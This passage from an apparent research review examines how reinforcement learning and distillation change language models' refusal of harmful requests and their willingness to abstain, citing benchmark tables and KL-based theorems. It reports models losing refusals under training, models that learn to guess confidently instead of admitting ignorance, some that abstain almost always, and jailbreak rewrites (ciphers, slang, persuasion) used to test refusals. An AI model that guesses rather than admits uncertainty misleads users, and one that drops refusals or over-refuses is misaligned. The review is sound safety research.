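Lu and colleagues also trained the same two SFT models with DPO on general preference data, and refusal fell more than it had with GRPO, by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The two methods used different data and different amounts of training, so the difference can't be attributed to the algorithms alone. The results do show that a 17-point drop is not unusual for this model when further training leaves out refusals.

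It is unclear how far this result carries over to larger models. OLMo-2-1B is small by current standards, and this copy was trained on only about 1% of the 4 trillion tokens in the model's full pretraining. Refusals seem to be more fragile at that stage. After the same SFT and DPO, a web branch made from the fully pretrained model still refused about 85% of harmful requests, compared with about 57% for the early one. Lu and colleagues ran GRPO only on the early branches, so the loss of refusals might have been smaller in a fully pretrained model.

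Their way of detecting refusals may also overstate the drop in refusals. They counted a response as a refusal if any of ten set phrases, such as "I cannot," appeared in its first 300 characters. This method agreed with WildGuard, a classifier that judges the meaning of a response, on 97 to 99% of the responses they checked. But those responses came from models after SFT and DPO, not after GRPO. A model just trained on thousands of arithmetic problems might answer a harmful request with a stray calculation, which would count as a failure to refuse even though it gives no harmful help.

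After DPO, the safety branch refused noticeably more often than the web branch, yet WildGuard's harmfulness ratings for their responses differed only weakly, if at all. Some of the refusals lost during GRPO may likewise have been replaced by useless answers rather than harmful ones.

### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Olmo 3's developers released the model as it stood after each training stage, which allows a test on a larger model with a complete modern training recipe. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Seven of them are the base model and three stages from each of its two main branches, Instruct (the ordinary chat model) and Think (the reasoning model). Each version responded once to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe.

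| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench (%) | Instruct, AILuminate (%) | Think, SORRY-Bench (%) | Think, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The unsafe rate rose during DPO in both the Think and Instruct branches, on both SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, even though the developers had included safety data in that stage. During reinforcement learning, it fell on both benchmarks for Think. For Instruct, it fell on SORRY-Bench but rose slightly on AILuminate.

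Some of these changes are too small to interpret. When Latif and colleagues retested the Instruct SFT model with the same settings, its result went from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8% to 5.4% on AILuminate. A difference of about one point can therefore arise with no change in the model. Instruct's changes during reinforcement learning (−1.4 and +0.9 points) are not much larger than that, but Think's are (−4.6 and −2.9). When scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, Think also improved markedly, fulfilling 46.3% of the requests after DPO and 34.6% after reinforcement learning, while Instruct barely improved.

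The final Think model is still less safe than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The gap was larger after SFT, at 5.9 and 9.0 points, when Think had learned only to copy reasoning traces, and it narrowed during reinforcement learning. Testing only the finished models would miss this and could lead someone to blame Think's reinforcement learning for the gap. The branches also used different data, so even the gap after SFT may not be entirely due to reasoning.

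Latif and colleagues tested finished checkpoints and could not vary what went into each stage, so they can't tell whether RLVR's rewards for correct math and code or something else in the same stage caused Think's unsafe rate to fall. The Olmo rates also cover only final answers, so they would not show whether Think's chain of thought became more harmful during reinforcement learning while its answers became safer.

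Tülu 3, from the same institute, had a less favorable result: its average safety score slipped during RLVR, though by less than during DPO.

A refusal rate can also stay steady while refusals become easier to undo. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a test of this in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct branch of Olmo 3.1, a later version of Olmo 3. The researchers put 32 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests in the prompt, then added different numbers of examples in which it helped with harmless ones. After SFT, the model complied with harmful requests more often as the number of harmless examples grew. This effect disappeared after DPO and didn't return after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore did not make the model's refusals easier to undo, at least with this kind of prompt. However, the Instruct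 branch is trained for chat, and its reinforcement learning may have had little in common with that used to train a reasoning model.

### The same base model with different rewards

The other five versions in Latif and colleagues' test are RL-Zero models. They had no safety training to lose, so they can't show erosion, but they are useful because they share a starting point and were rewarded for different tasks.

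| RL-Zero model | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe, AILuminate (%) | Request fulfilled, SORRY-Bench judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Mix of tasks | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| Math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| General | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

Training with math rewards barely changed the unsafe rate, which fell slightly on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other. Training on general tasks made the model much less safe. A plausible reason is that the base model often fails to give useful help with any request, harmful or not, and training on general requests taught it to do what people ask.

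The low rates for instruction following are harder to explain. The model had no examples of refusal to learn from, and some of its safe-looking answers may have had little substance. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged over 45 points depending on what the developers rewarded, so a finding about reinforcement learning on math may not hold for training that also rewards general helpfulness.

### VibeThinker-3B and its missing answers

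Latif and colleagues also compared VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model released by Weibo in 2026, with Qwen2.5-3B, which they describe as the model it was built on. They collected eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge them. The share of unsafe final answers was 12.3% for Qwen and 16.6% for VibeThinker. When the judge read the complete response, including any chain of thought, the rates were 10.5% and 15.4%.

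VibeThinker's developers combined several techniques to improve its reasoning, so the comparison measures their combined effect rather than the effect of RLVR alone. Missing answers can also easily distort a safety score. In a separate test with one response per request, VibeThinker gave a final answer to 63.8% of the AILuminate requests and 82.1% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Many responses reached the length limit before the chain of thought ended. Among VibeThinker's final answers, 18.3% were unsafe on AILuminate and 14.5% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 15.5% and 12.3% for Qwen. Counting missing answers as safe would lower VibeThinker's rates to 11.7% and 11.9%, making it look safer than Qwen.

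Latif and colleagues are right that reaching the length limit is not a refusal. Judging the complete response avoids most of this problem, so the rise from 10.5% to 15.4% is the more reliable result. But when they rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and translation, Qwen fulfilled more of them than VibeThinker did, averaging 38.0% compared with 29.0%. In the most effective style for each model, the rates were 94.3% and 58.8%. Some of VibeThinker's lower rate may again come from unfinished answers or failure to decode a cipher, but Qwen's refusals were already easy to get around before any reasoning training.

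### Why the results disagree

The table below leaves out models that had no safety training and VibeThinker, whose training can't be separated into stages.

| Model | Safety training before RL | KL penalty weight | Task accuracy, before and after RL | Judge | Change during RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B (math) | Qwen's own assistant training | 0.0001 | MATH500, 77.2% to 76.2% | HarmBench classifier | Harmful answers +2.3 |
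| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen's own assistant training | 0.001 | MATH500, 81.6% to 82.2% | HarmBench classifier | Harmful answers +4.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, OLMo-2-1B, web branch | SFT | Used, weight not given | Common divisors, near 0 to 59.4% | Refusal phrases | Refusals −16.9 |
| Lu and colleagues, OLMo-2-1B, safety branch | SFT | Used, weight not given | Common divisors, near 0 to 58.7% | Refusal phrases | Refusals −6.1 |
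| Latif and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT and DPO | None | Not tested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unsafe answers −1.4 and +0.9 |
| Latif and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT and DPO | None | Not tested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unsafe answers −4.6 and −2.9 |

The KL penalty doesn't explain the pattern. The largest drop in refusal occurred with a penalty in place, and Olmo 3's refusal fell little or not at all without one. A strong penalty might still help a given model, but only an experiment that varied the penalty and held everything else fixed could show whether it does.

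The choice of judge probably explains part of the difference. A count of refusal phrases falls whenever a model stops using those phrases, whatever it writes instead. The HarmBench classifier and Claude Haiku flag an answer only when it contains harmful help. If many of the OLMo-2-1B model's lost refusals turned into nonsense, a harm judge would have found a smaller change. The choice of judge can't explain the whole difference, because the two OLMo-2-1B branches went through the same GRPO training and were scored with the same phrase count, but still lost different amounts of refusal.

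The amount a model learns matters too. OLMo-2-1B went from failing at a task to solving most of the problems, while the safety-trained Qwen models hardly improved at math. A model that learns little would naturally change little in safety, so the Qwen results may be reassuring only about short runs on problems that a model can already solve. But extensive reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cause much erosion. The Olmo 3 Think models went through the full reinforcement learning stage of a released reasoning model and were no less safe afterward.

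The remaining possible explanation is a difference between the models. OLMo-2-1B was small, barely pretrained, and had learned to refuse from SFT alone. Olmo 3 was larger, fully pretrained, and had also been through DPO. DPO might make refusals more robust, as *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* suggests. In that study, harmless examples weakened the refusals of the SFT model but not those of the DPO model. Or DPO might remove the weakest refusals, leaving fewer for reinforcement learning to remove. The losses during DPO in Tülu 3, OLMo-2-1B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fit this second explanation. Running GRPO on the OLMo-2-1B branches after DPO, rather than directly after SFT, would help distinguish the two explanations.

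## Why might reinforcement learning disturb refusal less than copying worked solutions?

In the Qwen models that Cho and colleagues tested, SFT on reasoning traces raised the rate of harmful answers far more than RLVR did, although the safety-trained RLVR models also learned much less. Several groups think the general cause of such gaps is who writes the training text. RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on attempts it has just written, while distillation is off-policy because another model wrote the solutions. The argument is that a model can improve on its own attempts without changing much, so it keeps more of its earlier behavior, perhaps including its refusals.

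### Why a model's own attempts keep it close to where it started

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts, solves it by trial and error in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. A reward for correct answers is the same for both methods. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio of the two methods the same, the model will use algebra 75% of the time and trial and error 25%. Suppose instead that the model learns to copy a teacher that always uses trial and error. It also gets every answer right, but it no longer uses algebra, which was its usual method.

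KL divergence, the distance measure used in the KL penalty, quantifies this. The first model has moved ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 from its starting point, and the second has moved ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. If the model would have written the teacher's solution once in a million attempts, the distance is 13.8.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the general version. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over responses and $S$ the set of correct ones. Among all distributions $q$ that always give a correct response, the closest to $p$ is $p$ itself with the wrong responses removed, and its distance is

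$$\min_{q(S)=1} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln p(S)$$

They also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest fully correct policy, even without a KL penalty. The proof needs conditions that, as they acknowledge, neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee how a real model will behave.

The same formula suggests that reinforcement learning should disrupt a model more when the model has more to learn. A model that already solves 80% of its training problems has to move only 0.22 to solve them all, while one that solves 1% has to move at least 4.6. The before-and-after tests fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues' small model had nearly everything to learn and lost many refusals, while the safety-trained Qwen models had little to learn and changed little. Those models also differed in many other ways, so the fit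 is only suggestive.

### Experiments on forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO or SFT, under dozens of settings. They used no KL penalty. The SFT solutions for math came from DeepSeek-R1, so that part of the experiment is distillation. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models got worse on those benchmarks, most of all when trained on math, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. The six benchmarks cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, but not refusal.

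The same team looked for a predictor of forgetting that would work for either method. They used an image classifier small enough to retrain hundreds of times, and taught it to tell odd digits from even ones while tracking how well it still recognized clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, with an R² of 0.96 in the classifier, where 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.71 in the language models. When they used SFT to teach the classifier the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore cause little forgetting if the training examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway.

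Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) did include safety tests in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and measured the average loss across the other tasks, MATH, and two safety sets (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT responses. The table gives their results for the two larger models in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

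| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
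| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Countdown is also one of the puzzles on which Lu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model lost 10 to 18 points of refusal during GRPO. The 7B and 8B models learned it with no average loss across five tests, but only two of those tests measure safety. For Qwen, a 10-point fall on one safety set would have required gains totaling 11.5 points on the other four tests. Such gains are possible, since practice at Countdown might help with MATH, but a large loss of refusals looks unlikely.

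Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which one limited forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty, which they had set at 0.05, made little difference to forgetting except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacked GRPO's group comparison learned less but forgot similarly little. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting when they collected all the answers before training began. Most of that forgetting went away when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so the training text apparently needs to come from a recent version of the model.

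### What makes another model's text disruptive

Distance alone doesn't explain these results. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. By that measure, their 1B Llama model moved 70.6 during GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks, but it moved 61.1 during SFT on instruction following and lost 26.2 points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its old skill after reinforcement learning than after SFT, despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses another measure of drift and reports that an SFT model and an on-policy distilled model moved almost exactly the same distance, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%.

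One possible reason copying does more damage is that worked solutions contain tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found many such tokens in supervised fine-tuning data and hardly any in text the model wrote itself. Leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Style alone may also be enough to cause the damage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a very simple classifier, that fitting a teacher's stylistic preferences can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct.

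If this is right, distillation should do more harm when teacher and student are less alike. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that solutions written by a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model. None of these results concerns refusal specifically.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Two later studies dispute that it matters much who wrote the training text. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier comparisons ran SFT too aggressively. They blame the learning rate most. It controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and researchers usually choose it to get the best score on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that gaining the last point or two on that task can greatly reduce older abilities. When Qwen2.5-7B was taught to use tools, a lower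 learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities.

They also reran the worst SFT result in the table above, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU, with gentler settings. SFT then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their SFT models then failed to learn the task fully. Smaller batches may explain some of the difference, because they allow more updates in the same number of passes over the data.

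Joshi and colleagues tested nine older abilities, including refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks. Most of the losses they saw were on tests where the model writes a free response, as it does in both safety tests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Studies of forgetting that rely on multiple-choice benchmarks could therefore miss a loss of refusals.

Careful tuning didn't always fix SFT's shortcomings. On bar exam questions, the best balance found for SFT was a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9, while an on-policy alternative gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. In that method, the model writes its own attempt, and a copy of the model that has seen the worked solution corrects it token by token.

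In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether it matters who writes the training text. They distilled an 8B Llama model into a 1B one, using either the student's text or the teacher's and keeping everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whoever had written the text. But the teacher and student came from the same family, so the teacher's text was probably more like the student's own than DeepSeek-R1's would be like a Qwen model's. The comparison also didn't use reinforcement learning, and an average over seven benchmarks can't show what happened to refusal.

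These replies weaken the claim that SFT must forget more. They matter less for released reasoning models, because developers mostly tune those for reasoning scores. Joshi and colleagues trained on chemistry, tool use, law and general knowledge, so we don't yet know whether gentle SFT on long math traces could produce a strong reasoning model without weakening its refusals.

### A theorem about safety

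Cho and colleagues make a more specific argument, about safety itself. Take one prompt, and let $p(r)$ be the probability that the original model responds along path $r$, which could be a refusal or a particular way of solving a problem. Let $g(r)$ be the chance that this path earns the reward and $s(r)$ the chance that it is safe. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training looks for the new distribution $q$ that maximizes

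$$\sum_r q(r)\,g(r) \;-\; \beta \sum_r q(r) \ln \frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

Define a weight $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ for each path, and let $Z = \sum_r p(r)\,w(r)$ be the average weight under the original model. The objective can then be rewritten as

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*), \qquad q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{Z}$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $q = q^*$. Training multiplies each path's probability by its weight and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A path that the original model never takes therefore stays at probability zero, which is the simplest form of the on-policy argument.

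The model's new safety rate is the average of $s(r)$ under $q^*$, or $\mathbb{E}_p[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_p[w]$. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_p[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality, so the formula also gives the direction. Safety falls when the paths that earn more reward tend to be less safe. If reward and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This is the basis for their claim that RLVR can avoid the tradeoff between safety and capability.

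### A worked example

Suppose the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and otherwise complies. If neither response earns any reward, both have a weight of 1 and the refusal rate stays at 0.9.

Now suppose compliance earns the reward 20% of the time, as it might if the prompt asked for malware and the checker rewarded any code that ran. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on compliance is $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 = 7.39$, and the weight on refusal is still 1. The new refusal rate is

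$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 7.39} = \frac{0.9}{1.639} \approx 0.55$$

The covariance formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.639 = −0.575, and dividing it by the mean weight of 1.639 gives a change of −0.35.

For cases where reward and safety aren't independent, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions:

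$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_p[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(w/Z - 1)^2\big]}$$

In this example, the bound is about 1.17. No probability can change by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. A smaller $\beta$ loosens it further, up to a limit of 3.

The penalty weight also strongly affects the refusal rate. The table uses the same prompt and the same 20% chance of reward.

| Penalty weight β | Weight on complying | Refusal rate at the optimum |
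|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 55% |
| 0.04 (used in DeepSeekMath) | 148 | 6% |
| 0.001 (Cho and colleagues' 32B model) | about 10⁸⁷ | practically 0% |

With a penalty weight of 0.001, even a 1% chance of reward for complying would reduce the refusal rate to 0.04%. Cho and colleagues used a penalty ten times weaker than that for their 7B models. Penalties this small barely restrain the model, so almost all the protection in the theorem has to come from independence.

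These settings also mean that training doesn't reach the optimum the theorem describes. At that optimum, a model would almost always solve any training problem it had previously solved once in a thousand tries. The 32B model still missed 18% of MATH500 after training. Its refusals may have survived partly because training stopped before the optimum, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Harmful prompts are missing from the training

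A more basic difficulty is that the theorem treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its response to one without affecting its responses to others. The training objective averages over the prompts in the training set, which in these experiments are math or coding problems. The model's response to a harmful request outside that set affects neither the reward nor the KL penalty. If the developers had included harmful prompts and given no reward for any response to them, the penalty would at least have favored the original refusal rate.

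Independence is easy to satisfy on math problems because almost every response to one is safe. Training on math changes how the model responds to harmful requests only because the same weights produce both its math and its refusals, and the theorem has no term for this. The on-policy argument has a similar gap. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence measured on the new task predicted losses on other tasks, but they say they cannot explain the mechanism.

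There is good evidence that the shared weights matter. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model for safety, then fine-tuned them on the GSM8K math problems, apparently with SFT. The further a model moved from its starting point, the more its safety reward fell, though larger models lost less. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that GRPO can have a similar effect.

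Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, measured drift on prompts unrelated to math by comparing three 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On ethics questions, KL divergence was 410 for an SFT model, 27 for DeepSeek's distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR, which they use as their example of GRPO. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the figures were 474, 357 and 346. DeepScaleR's developers started from DeepSeek's distilled model, so its drift includes the effects of distillation. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of GRPO, and DeepScaleR's low figure on ethics isn't clear support for the on-policy argument.

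Independence can also fail outright when the training goes beyond math. A reward for helpful responses to general requests may give credit for complying and none for refusing, as in the worked example. Latif and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the model rewarded on general tasks was by far the least safe of the five Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Even a pure math reward creates a milder version of the problem, because it rewards lucky guesses but gives no credit for saying that a question has no answer.

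## Does rewarding only correct answers teach a model always to answer?

In RLVR on math, a checker that rewards only correct answers gives no reward when a model responds to a hard problem with "I don't know." If the model stops abstaining as a result, it may also become less willing to decline harmful requests, even though the math problems were harmless and gave it no reason to refuse.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

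Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are correct, five are wrong, and in one the model writes "I don't know." With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Under GRPO, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. The "I don't know" attempt gets −0.58, the same as each wrong answer.

But guessing sometimes earns a reward, which abstaining never does. The seven attempts have an average advantage of +0.08, so over many similar groups the model learns to answer rather than abstain.

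If all eight attempts fail, training pushes the model neither toward answering nor toward abstaining. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from problems the model can solve at least occasionally. One lucky guess among seven abstentions is enough to create it, since the guess gets +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. Trying is the better choice on these problems, but ordinary training sets contain only problems with known answers, so the model never sees a case in which it should have abstained.

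### The Hallucination Tax study

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models that learn to always answer also do so when a problem has no answer. They trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They used PPO instead of GRPO, but an abstention still earns 0, so training still favors answering over abstaining.

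Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. In one example, "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" became "the set of some positive integers." In a manually checked sample, 87% of the altered problems were properly unanswerable. The test set, called SUM, contains 246 altered problems that people verified. They also used 600 math word problems from UMWP, an existing set of unanswerable problems, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

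Before training, the models abstained on only about 0 to 20% of these questions on average. Training removed much of that abstention. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%. After training, nine of the twelve combinations of model and test set had abstention rates of 2% or less.

These rates may be somewhat too low. The prompts told the models to put "I don't know" in the final-answer box, and only that exact phrase counted as abstaining. A model that instead said a fact was missing would have been scored as failing to abstain.

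### Adding problems that have no answer

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. Each cell in the table shows the result after ordinary RLVR, followed by the result with the replacement. The last column averages the results on five sets of solvable math problems.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP (%) | Abstention, SelfAware (%) | Abstention, SUM test (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
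|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 49.4 → 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 33.8 → 31.8 |

Three of the four models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions, but lost an average of 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The loss was larger on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 5 points on GSM8K and 7 on a set of 40 competition problems. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, while replacing half of them cut Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%.

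Song and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, since the training included no factual questions. That is possible, but a model that wrote "I don't know" in response to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. Their answerable test questions were all math problems, so they would not have revealed this. The 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is hard to interpret without a matching set of factual questions that it could answer.

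The small math model hardly learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set. This is probably because it almost never wrote "I don't know" at first, so it rarely earned the reward for doing so.

### Penalizing wrong answers

Another remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from trying, so abstaining pays better only when

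$$\lambda > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, then with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right. To make declining the better choice, the penalty must exceed 1 point on a problem the model solves half the time, and 9 points on one it solves 90% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that got 70% of the problems right when it answered. The formula puts the threshold at a penalty of about 2.3, but the model kept answering with a penalty of about 3. They explain results like this as a race, in which practice can raise the model's success rate enough to make guessing worthwhile again before the model gives up. With a penalty of about 9, the model gave up in both runs and eventually answered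 at most 3% of the problems, though it had been able to solve most of them. The larger penalty therefore didn't teach it to distinguish the problems it could solve from those it couldn't.

Rewarding abstention directly can backfire in the same way. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), models that learned to answer questions by searching received a small reward of 0.05 for abstaining. Those trained by reinforcement learning from scratch ended up abstaining 99.9% of the time. At that reward, abstaining earns more on average than guessing whenever a guess has less than a 5% chance of being right, which may be common early in training.

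Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, compared several rewards on two Qwen3 models that already wrote long chains of thought. They trained the models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles of varying difficulty and also tested them on Sudoku, which they had not used in training. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention.

| Model | Reward in training | Countdown accuracy (%) | Countdown abstention (%) | Sudoku abstention (%) |
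|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 59.7 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 64.1 | 0.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Abstaining earns 0 | 62.7 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same, plus rewritten failures | 61.0 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Before training | 63.3 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Standard | 56.4 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Abstaining earns 0 | 68.2 | 24.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same, plus rewritten failures | 67.3 | 32.5 | 38.9 |

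The standard reward nearly eliminated abstention on Countdown, as the mechanism predicts. Making abstention worth more than a wrong answer helped the 14B model but not the 8B one, even though abstaining would have earned more reward on average on any puzzle the 8B model solved less than half the time. Guan and colleagues attribute the 8B model's result to the shortage of abstentions in its own attempts. They took each failed attempt, replaced its final answer with an admission of failure, and added this version to the training batch with a reward of 0. This raised abstention in both models on both Countdown and Sudoku.

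They also tried SFT on a fixed set of correct solutions and appropriate abstentions. This worked on Countdown, but on Sudoku the 8B model abstained 95% of the time and solved no puzzles.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) combines the two kinds of training, with SFT on examples of abstention followed by GRPO on the data from Song and colleagues. After SFT, the model should sometimes abstain, so that GRPO has abstentions to reward.

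### AbstentionBench and released models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of abstention, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

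The benchmark's evidence on RLVR comes from Tülu 3, which Kirichenko and colleagues tested after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during SFT and DPO, then got worse during RLVR. They found the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT.

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 24% in abstention, measures the effect of SFT on reasoning traces, not of reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing s1.1-32B and DeepSeek's distilled 70B model with the chat models they started from. The drop appeared even on math and science questions. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

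Training a model to imitate solutions could discourage it from abstaining, even without a reward. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions when it collected R1's reasoning examples, so those examples would rarely, if ever, include a chain of thought that ends in "I don't know." This filter favors answering in much the same way as a reward for correct answers does.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that both distilled and RL-trained reasoning models try to answer almost everything. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, compared with 76 for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model and 63 for a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. On questions all three models attempted, each was right about 17% of the time, so the extra answers didn't reflect better knowledge. However, the distilled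 model didn't start from the Instruct version, so these are not before-and-after tests.

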